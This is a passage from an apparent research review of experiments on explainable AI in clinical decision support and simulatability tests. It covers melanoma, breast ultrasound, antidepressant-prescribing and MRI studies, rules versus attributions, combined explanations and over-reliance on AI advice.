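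The participants' ratings also rose. Average usability, on a scale from 0 to 100, went from 60.3 to 68.5 and then to 72.7. Senior doctors' satisfaction with the explanation went from 15.9 to 28.6 and then to 31.6, but the first increase means little because the first version had no explanation. Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance, but they would also do so if people who liked the system rated it highly and followed its advice, whether or not the advice was good.

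*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such experiments, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often also raises their accuracy, and over-reliance cannot occur. The researchers acknowledge this limit and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

### Raising the amount of explanation step by step

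In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US health professionals to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. About 60% were radiologists, 18% were oncologists and the rest had other jobs in breast cancer care. They classified ten images in each of five stages. They first worked alone, then with the AI's label, then with a probability for each diagnosis. In the fourth stage the system also highlighted the suspected tumour, and in the fifth it distinguished highlighted areas of high and low confidence. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

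Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness changed along with the explanation. The stages were also cumulative, so nobody saw the highlighted tumour without the probabilities, and a benefit at that stage could have come from either or both.

Rezaeian and colleagues compared the later stages with the stage that showed only a label. Mental demand hardly changed. Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the system highlighted the tumour (p = 0.015), but only 0.21 points higher at the last stage, which had the most information (p = 0.185). If extra information were itself stressful, the last stage should have been the most stressful. The 0.39-point increase was the only significant result in six comparisons, and a standard correction for six comparisons would raise its p-value to 0.09.

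The paper doesn't report accuracy for each stage, so it is unclear whether highlighting the tumour helped clinicians diagnose it. Instead, the paper breaks accuracy down by the AI's confidence and compares it with the label-only stage, where clinicians were right 73.8% of the time. It reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for high-confidence labels (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low-confidence ones (p = 0.675).

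Those figures are inconsistent. For the other three outcomes in the same analysis, the high-confidence and low-confidence estimates are about equally precise, so the larger effect on accuracy should have the smaller p-value. The paper probably swapped the two effects by mistake, which would make the loss on high-confidence labels 8.7 points.

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute that loss to over-reliance. But clinicians' agreement with high-confidence labels was only 0.11 points higher on the rating scale than their agreement with labels that had no confidence score, and the difference wasn't significant. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the 8.7-point loss. The images at the later stages may have been harder, or the AI may have made more mistakes on them.

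The scoring also ties accuracy closely to acceptance of the AI's advice. When a clinician's agreement with the AI was above neutral, the team counted the AI's diagnosis as the clinician's own. Only clinicians who disagreed chose their own diagnosis.

### Dermatologists with outlined regions and named features

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a combined explanation on 116 clinicians: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and one nurse consultant who specialised in skin cancer screening.

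The system resembles a concept bottleneck. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles (nevi) with features from an agreed list, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and marked where each feature was. A network learned to predict the features from the images, and the system classifies a mole as a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The label therefore follows from a simple rule, but participants saw concepts and locations. The screen showed the name of each feature, whether the evidence for it was strong or weak, and an outline of the region that contributed most to it according to Grad-CAM.

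The outlines replaced an ordinary heatmap because the dermatologists who advised on the design found that its colours hid the mole, so they would have had to switch between the heatmap and the plain picture. An outline leaves the mole visible but doesn't show which parts inside it mattered more.

Participants judged 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They had no AI in the first round, the AI's label in the second, and the label with the explanation in the third. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles judged correctly. The AI's own balanced accuracy was 81% on a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, so roughly 19% of its labels were wrong.

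| | No AI | AI label | AI label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's label raised accuracy by 6.1 points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9, which could well be chance (p = 0.34). The explanation also made people agree with the AI more often (p = 0.009), and it raised their trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Agreement with wrong labels didn't rise significantly, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

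A rough estimate from these figures suggests that the explanation did not make the dermatologists better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If 19% of the labels they saw were wrong, they accepted about 80.4% of the right labels without the explanation and 82.2% with it. Their *d′*, which measures how well they told the two apart, would then be about 0.52 without the explanation and 0.46 with it. Accepting 1.8 points more right labels and 4.9 points more wrong ones would raise their accuracy by about half a point when the AI is right 81% of the time. The same change would lower their accuracy if the AI were right less than about 73% of the time.

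The readers' trust also varied more with whether they agreed with the AI than with the strength of the evidence it reported. Trust averaged 7.6 out of 10 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed, but it was practically the same for strong and weak evidence (6.95 and 6.96). When both the reader and the AI diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI named the features that the reader had picked in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). A dermatologist may reasonably trust a system that notices the same features she does, but she may also miss errors they both make.

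For harmless moles that correlation was slightly negative, which Chanda and colleagues attribute to the labelling. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training images had explained most harmless moles with the term "melanoma simulator". The network learned to use the term the same way, but many participants didn't accept it. An explanation built from expert concepts can therefore reproduce one expert's labelling habits.

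#### Why this can't be credited to the combination

Chanda and colleagues note that any effect can be attributed only to the explanation as a whole, because they didn't test its components separately. Suppose outlined regions alone would have produced 75% accuracy and named features alone 71%. Showing both would then be almost 2 points worse than showing only the outlines, but the study's results would be the same. They would also be the same if the two figures were reversed, in which case showing only the named features would be best.

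The small effect on accuracy is just as hard to attribute to any one part. One part might help while the other misleads, so the small effect doesn't show that both are useless. The statement about strong or weak evidence is a third part that could have changed decisions by itself.

The explanation also always came in the last round, on moles that most participants had already judged twice. Two weeks is long enough to forget many of them, but the participants had more practice by then. Some of the increase in confidence might have appeared in a third round without an explanation.

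#### The eye-tracking follow-up

The same group got a clearer gain in accuracy when it changed several things at once. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists judge 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's label and later with the explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), a gain of a little under half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

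The AI was better than before, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the test set the images came from. That implies about two wrong labels among each dermatologist's 16 images. Someone who accepted every label would have scored about 86.5%, more than the dermatologists did with or without explanations. In such a study, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by making people accept the AI's labels more often.

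However, agreeing with the AI more often doesn't seem to explain the whole gain in accuracy. Among the 753 decisions with usable eye recordings, agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Even if all the additional agreement was with correct labels, it would raise accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the 753 decisions are only part of the data, but better judgement may explain some of the gain.

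A second look at the images could explain the result more simply, since the doctors again saw the same images first without explanations. The team cites radiology studies to argue that doctors remember few medical images, but acknowledges that the first round could still have affected the second. Varying the order would have helped separate the effect of the explanations from that of a second look.

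Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why accuracy improved this time. Participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence, the AI was more accurate, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest AI confidence. The earlier study showed several explanations, including weak ones, which the team thinks may have confused participants. That would support the argument that more explanation isn't always better, but no experiment has varied only the number of explanations.

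A smaller group of 25, tested with a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. This gain wasn't significant (p = 0.31), but it is close to the webcam group's 3.2 points, so the two results don't conflict.

When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped on average 14.2 times per image without an explanation and 16.7 times with one. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7, so they evidently examined a case longer before overruling the AI. The extra stops with explanations may reflect mental effort, or simply that there was more on the screen to look at.

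The two studies also differ on who benefits from explanations. In the earlier one, people with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of moles under magnification, benefited slightly more, while in the later one, years of experience as a dermatologist made no difference. A dermatologist can have practised for 20 years and rarely use dermoscopy, so the two measures may have classed different people as experienced.

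### Prescribing heuristics against patient features

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared a rule-like explanation with an attribution-like one. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each participant chose a drug for 17 short patient descriptions, five without AI help and twelve with an AI recommendation.

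The recommendations were simulated, and one in three was wrong. The team told participants that each came from a different model, so that a bad recommendation wouldn't lower their opinion of the next one.

A recommendation came with one of four explanations:

- no explanation;
- an empty one, which stated that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
- four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation;
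- prescribing heuristics relevant to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

Five experienced specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a worst one (0). Participants averaged 0.357 without the AI. The last column below combines the first two in the experiment's proportion of two right recommendations for every wrong one.

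| Average score | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Empty explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing heuristics | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

When the AI's recommendations were right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When they were wrong, clinicians who saw patient features did significantly worse than they did with no AI (p = 0.004). Scores under wrong advice were highest with heuristics, but the difference between heuristics and patient features wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that rules protect people better than attributions do. Based on the published margins of error, the p-value for that difference would be around 0.07 before any correction for the number of comparisons.

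The clinicians' ratings gave no sign that they found the more harmful explanation less helpful. When the recommendation was wrong, they rated its helpfulness at 3.48 out of 5 with patient features and 3.36 with heuristics, a gap that could be due to chance.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the list of features misled people because it was easy to absorb and contained less information. Another possibility is that heuristics let a clinician check the drug. One of the wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease and high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. A list that includes heart disease makes it seem that the AI considered it. A heuristic about which drugs suit such a patient could expose the mistake.

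An anchor wouldn't offer this check because it describes the model, whereas the heuristics came from two specialists and their validity doesn't depend on the AI. If a model wrongly recommends venlafaxine, an accurate anchor might be "if the patient has tried one other antidepressant and is over 30, then venlafaxine". The heuristics are closer to the expert-written rules in FLUENT, but FLUENT uses its rules to explain a label, and these heuristics could contradict one. The result therefore can't be applied to rules extracted from a model.

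No participant saw features and heuristics together either. Adding a heuristic might reduce the harm from a list of features, as adding a heatmap seems to have reduced the harm from text in the chest X-ray experiment. Clinicians might also read the short list of features and skip the heuristic.

The AI's recommendations did not improve the clinicians' overall score, which was 0.356 with them and 0.357 without. Accepting every recommendation would have given them 0.667. Many participants apparently gave the AI little attention, so explaining its advice could not have helped them much. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" chose it 5% of the time, close to the 4% or so expected from picking at random from 24 drugs. The team recruited online over two days and paid everyone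 the same $20, so some participants may not have taken the task very seriously.

A smaller study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi et al., 2025), also included a rule-like explanation. It involved ten doctors and an AI that predicted whether a patient needed to go to hospital. The doctors rated SHAP scores, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is meant to be readable by design because it displays how its variables depend on one another. A path through a decision tree is a list of if-then conditions, so the study compared a kind of rule with an attribution. But the ratings concern how understandable and actionable each explanation was, and the doctors disagreed so much that no two of them reached even the usual threshold for moderate agreement on any method.

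A thesis by Orlowska, apparently about the same doctors, reports that they followed the advice 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. Even if all 14 predictions they rejected in every 100 were wrong, they still accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so over-reliance was at least 72%. The thesis reports reliance for the explanations as a group. The result suggests that neither the tree nor the scores reliably alerted the doctors to wrong predictions, but ten doctors are too few to rank the two.

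### A heatmap alone as the baseline to beat

Tests of heatmaps alone give a baseline for judging what an added rule or sentence contributes. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a heatmap from a method called SmoothGrad. The prediction significantly raised their accuracy, from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heatmap brought it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. It amounts to one more correctly read scan for every five surgeons.

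A heatmap might fail to help because it contains too little information, and a second form could then add what is missing. It might also fail because neurosurgeons can already see what it highlights. This would follow from Finzel's argument that experts often need only a quick confirmation, and a second form then wouldn't help them either. The experiment doesn't show which reason is correct. The heatmap also came last each time, as the explanation did in both melanoma studies, so practice could account for even the 0.8 points.

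The gains over the AI's label alone are similar in size: 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons' heatmap, and 0.9 and 2.8 for the dermatologists' outlines and named features. They suggest that the advantage of two forms over one is likely to be small. If a combined explanation adds between 1 and 3 points to a label, its advantage over the better of its parts could easily be a single point, which is too small for experiments of this size to detect reliably. Comparing these gains doesn't measure the value of adding concepts to a heatmap, because the tasks, the readers and the AIs all differed.

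The label itself helped far more, by 5.2 points for the neurosurgeons and 6.1 for the dermatologists, but the antidepressant prescribers gained nothing from it. A likely reason is that the neurosurgeons and dermatologists followed the AI most of the time, while the prescribers rarely did. It may also matter that a dermatologist can look at the mole again when the AI disagrees with her, whereas a psychiatrist has no comparable way to check which drug will work.

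### Text from language models, and a comparison with both single forms

The skin-diagnosis experiments with primary care physicians and lay people, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared AI predictions alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanation. According to DHInsights, physicians' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the explanation added. The difference wasn't significant, so the explanation may not have affected accuracy. But it did bring physicians' confidence closer in line with whether they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague, even if her first diagnosis is no better.

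Lay people reacted differently. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when shown with the text. When the AI was right, they gained more from the text than from the prediction alone or from pictures of similar skin conditions. The text made them more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as it did for the doctors and students in the chest X-ray experiment. The experiments don't appear to have paired the text with a heatmap.

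In *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease*, specialists compared SHAP scores alone, Grad-CAM heatmaps alone, and the two together. They found the scores hard to understand without further explanation, and the heatmaps easy to understand but not enough to make them confident in a diagnosis. They preferred the combination for both understanding and confidence.

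Those are opinions about the explanations, and the paper's trust score is a generous summary of them. It reaches 100% by adding the 80% of experts who trusted the model only conditionally to the 20% who trusted it fully. The comparison is also uneven, because the SHAP scores explained the patient's clinical data and the heatmaps explained the brain scan. An expert who saw only one of them had no explanation for half of the model's input. The combination may have seemed better because it covered both halves, and pairing the brain-scan heatmap with a similar display for the clinical data might have done as well.

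## Tests of whether people can predict the model

The experiments with professionals never compared a combined explanation with each of its parts. Some simulation tests have done so, but with students and online workers. In a simulation test, people predict the model's output instead of judging the case itself, and an explanation counts as useful if it makes those predictions more accurate.

In forward simulation, a person studies some examples and then predicts the model's output for a new input. She might see 16 photographs of moles with the classifier's labels and explanations, then guess the classifier's label for a 17th. In counterfactual simulation, she sees one input with its output and predicts the output for an edited version of that input, such as the same mole with a regular border.

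The test cases must differ from the explained cases, because an explanation can give away the model's answer. LIME displays the model's predicted probability along with its feature scores, so anyone who reads "melanoma 0.93" can name the label without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list three earlier studies with this problem, known as answer leakage, all of which tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them.

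### A composite of four explanations

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other judged from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

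- LIME, which gave weights for five features;
- an Anchors rule;
- a prototype, which was the most similar case the model had stored, with scores for the features that mattered to the match;
- a decision-boundary example, which changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped;
- a composite of all four, with only the last step of the decision-boundary example.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, the second time with explanations of the original inputs on screen.

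The model was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer every time. They also had to answer every question, whereas participants in Ribeiro's comparison of anchors with LIME could say "I don't know". Allowing that answer favours rules that are precise but apply to few cases.

The table shows how much accuracy changed between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The test-type and data-type columns group the same answers in different ways.

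| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors rule | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
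| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only LIME on income records (p = .014) and prototypes in counterfactual tests (p = .032) gave significant results, and even these are uncertain. The data-type columns contain ten comparisons, and a standard correction for ten would raise LIME's p-value to .14. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of each gain, though it should affect results for all five kinds of explanation about equally.

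On income records, the composite contained the LIME explanation but improved accuracy by 10.9 points less than LIME alone. The margins of error are too wide for this to be strong evidence against combining forms. Assuming the two groups are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the composite to 24 points in favour of LIME. On film reviews, the composite and the best single form, the prototype, were almost level, and either could be better by up to 15 points.

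Students still rated the composite second only to LIME, on both kinds of data, when asked whether the explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Those ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly.

### Why the composite may have failed

One possible reason is that four explanations were more than students could take in. This should do the most harm in the forward test, where students had to remember what they had read, and the composite did worse there than in the counterfactual test. Some students also said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. But prototypes alone also did worse in the forward test, and the gap between the composite's two results could be due to chance.

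Another possibility is dilution, where the most useful part gets only a share of the reader's attention. The composite should then do about as well as the average of its parts. It gained 0.3 points on income records, where its four parts averaged 5.8, and 3.8 points on film reviews, where the parts averaged 1.1. Because it was well below the average in one case and above it in the other, the data don't clearly support dilution either.

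Low statistical power is enough to explain the result. With samples of this size, comparisons involving the composite groups could reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more. Hase and Bansal required only three complete tests per condition before assigning the remaining students to the composite. Their results are compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Their examples suggest a further reason, that sometimes none of the parts contained the information students needed. The model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. The Anchors rule's only condition was the word "bittersweet", so the rule did not apply once the edit removed that word. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which suggested that the prediction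 would stay the same. The decision-boundary example contained different edits, and the prototype explanation marked no important words. Only seven of 13 answers were right with explanations, and no form improved on the first round.

Combining these four would take longer to read and still not show which changes flip the prediction. Rules are especially hard to use for edits like this one, because an anchor covers only inputs that meet its conditions. Adding a heatmap probably wouldn't show what the model does with other inputs.

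### Rules and weights in a larger experiment

A newer experiment, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), had ten times as many participants. It tested 340 people online on two small neural networks, which classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. Participants saw the labels only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that knowing about wine or mushrooms wouldn't help them. The rules formed a decision tree. Each weight was a number to multiply by an attribute, such as a wine's alcohol content, and the results were then added up.

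Whether rules or weights worked better depended on the data. For mushrooms, participants who could see the explanation predicted the model's output correctly 78.7% of the time with rules and 65.6% with weights. For wine, participants who had to rely on memory were correct 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with rules. Rules were also harder to remember. Accuracy fell by 11 to 15 percentage points when the rules were not on screen, while accuracy with weights did not change significantly.

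The trials with the tree on screen tested reading more than prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues hid the tree's own prediction, but anyone who followed its branches correctly would have matched the network 90% of the time. The trials without the tree better show what people had learned about the model.

In the counterfactual task, which differed from Hase and Bansal's, participants had to change one property of a wine or mushroom to flip the network's output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules, perhaps because the tree's thresholds poorly matched the points where the network's output changed.

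In the group given a "hybrid" explanation, each trial with an explanation showed either the rules or the weights, chosen at random. The experiment therefore tested switching between the two forms rather than a combined explanation.

The team also built a computer model of how participants reason and fitted it to each person's answers. In the hybrid wine condition, the model mostly followed the decision tree because this took 9.1 seconds, compared with 11.1 for estimating from the weights, which was slightly more accurate. If people behave the same way when shown both forms, they may use the quicker one rather than the more accurate one. This is a prediction that the team did not observe directly, but the model's simulated accuracies correlated closely with those of real participants (.91).

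### How much explanation people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of a single form of explanation. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and showed them photographs of places such as bedrooms. Three groups got explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, each with a positive or negative weight. These participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the software added up the weights for each of four possible labels. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each label instead.

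| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median seconds per photograph | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Model's output predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The last row needs careful reading because the team inferred the concept groups' predictions from the boxes participants ticked, taking the label with the highest score. The team chose only photographs for which ticking exactly the correct boxes would give the right label, so every error came from missing a concept or seeing one that wasn't there.

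People took nearly half a minute longer with 32 concepts than with 8, and their predictions were no more accurate, though not clearly less accurate either. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts, but they base that limit on how well people recognized concepts and on which explanations people preferred. When participants chose between longer explanations that were more often correct and shorter ones that were less often correct, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% picked 64.

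Specialists might cope better with concept explanations. One example from the paper explains "bedroom" with 37 concepts, including sconces and ottomans, whereas a dermatologist has practised recognising irregular borders for years. A clinical system would also detect the concepts itself, so the dermatologist would only have to check them. Checking would still take time, and adding a rule or a heatmap would make it take longer.

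*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) got the opposite result when it added different kinds of explanation one at a time. It explained models that combine several kinds of input, such as a photograph and a question about it. For each of three tasks, 15 people with some knowledge of machine learning predicted the model's outputs on 20 cases. Three people saw only the first component in the table below, three saw the first two, and so on.

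| Components shown | Questions about photographs | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important parts of each input | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| + links between the inputs | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| + what activated the model's main internal features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| + other cases that activated the same features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| + how much each feature counted towards the output | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

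Accuracy rose at almost every step, but this is weak evidence against the idea that more explanation overwhelms people, because each figure comes from three people and 60 answers. On the questions about photographs, the score rose from 43 correct answers to 49 when the last component was added, which could easily be chance.

The other cases may account for much of people's accuracy. In an extra test on the same questions, people who saw only those cases and the feature weights scored 71.7%, the same as people who saw the first four components. Someone who knew this beforehand might show two components instead of five.

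Answer leakage is a bigger problem here, because the explanations described the same case that participants had to predict. Suppose the question asks for the colour of a bus and the model answers "blue". If the strongest internal feature responds to blue objects, the other cases will show blue objects too. A participant can then pick "blue" from four options without learning how the model would answer a new question. The perfect scores on sentiment could have a similar cause.

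The study's 900 predictions took 35 hours, or about two minutes and 20 seconds each. That is more than three times as long as doctors and students spent on an X-ray shown with both a heatmap and text. Participants also said they felt much more confident when several components pointed to the same output. This confidence helps when the components are right, but an expert checking advice could become just as confident in a wrong label.

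### Concepts with their locations

The strongest support for a combined explanation comes from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*. They argue that a heatmap shows where a model looks but not what it sees there, and their method adds the missing part. CRAFT takes many crops from pictures that the network puts in the same class, and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table **A**. It then approximates that table by multiplying two smaller ones with no negative numbers:

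$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Each column of **W** is a concept, a pattern of activation that recurs across crops, and **U** records how strongly each concept appears in each crop. CRAFT can show where a concept is in a picture by applying Grad-CAM to the concept's score instead of the class score, which produces a separate heatmap for each concept.

These concepts have no names, so viewers have to work out what typical image crops share. When asked to find the odd one out among five crops, 37 lay people succeeded 61% of the time and 36 machine learning experts 70%. Named concepts such as "irregular border" would need less guesswork, so the results may not fully apply to them.

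Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a benchmark from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). That earlier study used the benchmark to compare heatmap methods with 1,150 people. Over three sessions, participants study pictures with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs for new pictures. The table gives the average accuracy across the sessions.

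| | Husky or wolf | Fossil leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Concepts without locations | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| Concepts with locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On the husky task, where participants had to discover the classifier's bias, concepts with locations beat the better of the two single forms by almost 10 points. The combined gain was still about 11 points less than the sum of the two separate gains (a negative interaction), because each form alone gave a large gain. On the leaf task, the combination beat the better single form by only 1.5 points and the best heatmap method in the benchmark by 1.1.

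On the fox pictures, where the model's failures were hard to understand, people given the combination did nearly 8 points worse than people given no explanation. The interaction was positive, at about 6 points, only because the combination did less harm than the two forms' separate harms added together. No method clearly beat the baseline on this task. Colin and colleagues had already found that the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely between tasks.

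CRAFT has the four conditions that a fair comparison needs, but they differ in more than the form of explanation. The Grad-CAM heatmap explains the class, while the maps in the combination explain individual concepts. Participants who saw concepts without locations got a general list for the class, while those who saw the combination could also see from the maps which concepts mattered in each picture. The 10-point gain could therefore come from knowing which concepts mattered in a picture as well as from knowing where they were. Adding a group that saw each picture with its own list of concepts, but no map, would separate the two effects. The table of results also has no margins of error, so the small differences on leaves may be due to chance.

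*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same experiment, with no new participants. In the first melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, a similar pairing barely changed the accuracy of dermatologists' diagnoses. Those dermatologists could see the AI's label and were judging moles, while CRAFT's participants had to work out what the model was doing.

### Language models as explainers and as readers

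Much of the simulation research from 2026 concerns language models that explain their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares those explanations with feature attributions put into words. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question about the same passage. The predictor guesses the model's new answer, then guesses again after reading the explanation. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth made this comparison and found that a model's written step-by-step reasoning helps much more than attributions in predicting its answers. One reason may be that the reasoning contains facts that help answer the new question, whether or not it describes how the model works.

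In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, from a fairly small one to Claude Opus 4.8, read another model's explanations and predicted how its output would change if its input were different. The model's ordinary explanations did not improve these predictions. After it was trained to explain itself, its explanations improved the weaker readers' predictions but made the stronger readers' predictions worse. The new explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the output, and those claims were often wrong.

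The readers were software. If people react the same way, an explanation that helps a novice could mislead a specialist who would have predicted better without it. However, software readers can bypass explanations, as the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* indicates. A language model may predict another's answer just because both would answer alike. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests both people and software, using explanations written by GPT-4, an older model.

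Researchers still run simulation tests of heatmaps on people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned from heatmaps on time-series plots and then predicted the AI's classifications without the heatmaps. The heatmaps overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that determined the class. A study of combined explanations could vary the correctness of one part in the same way to test whether an accurate rule makes up for a poor heatmap.

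### From predicting the model to deciding about a patient

A dermatologist needs to know whether the classifier's label is right. She rarely needs to predict the label, because it is on her screen. Someone could predict the classifier perfectly without knowing whether the mole is dangerous. The dermatologist could also reject a label because the heatmap highlights a ruler, even if she couldn't predict the classifier's label for any other photograph.

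Prediction tests and decision tests can give very different results. In the meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people predicted the AI equally well with either kind of explanation, but when they made the decisions themselves, they caught its mistakes much less often with one kind than with the other.

Simulation is more relevant when a clinic is choosing or checking a system. If a combined explanation helps staff discover that the classifier labels almost any mole next to a ruler as melanoma, they can discount those labels or refuse to buy the product. CRAFT's husky result suggests that showing concepts with their locations could help people discover such patterns.

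A simulation test is also more informative about decisions when researchers report results separately for the cases that the model gets wrong. A specialist who usually knows the right diagnosis can predict an accurate model well by assuming that it agrees with her. Only her predictions on the model's errors show whether an explanation has taught her when not to trust the model. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the test will contain few errors unless the researchers add more, as Hase and Bansal did.

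## Experts' ratings, preferences and interviews

Prediction tests measure how well people understand a model, but a clinic also needs to know whether its staff will read an explanation and what they find missing from it. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. In several recent studies, clinicians rated explanations or talked about them. Some of these studies included rules, unlike most of the decision experiments.

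### Attributions, rules and counterfactuals for patients at risk

In the July 2026 preprint *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate three kinds of explanation for a neural network. The network estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The participants came from two US university health systems and worked in critical care or hospital medicine, where staff have to recognise such patients.

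Each participant assessed five patients. For every patient, they learned that the network had raised an alert, read a table of measurements and ranked the five measurements that best indicated danger. They then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order:

- an attribution from a method called Integrated Gradients, which scores how much each measurement changed the prediction compared with a baseline, here the median of 100 other patients;
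- a rule from Anchors, listing conditions that would keep the patient in the top 5% of risk;
- a counterfactual, showing changes that would take the patient out of the top 5%.

After each explanation, participants could revise their ranking. They also rated their agreement with statements about the explanation, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average over the five patients | Attribution | Rule | Counterfactual |
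|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Measurements whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

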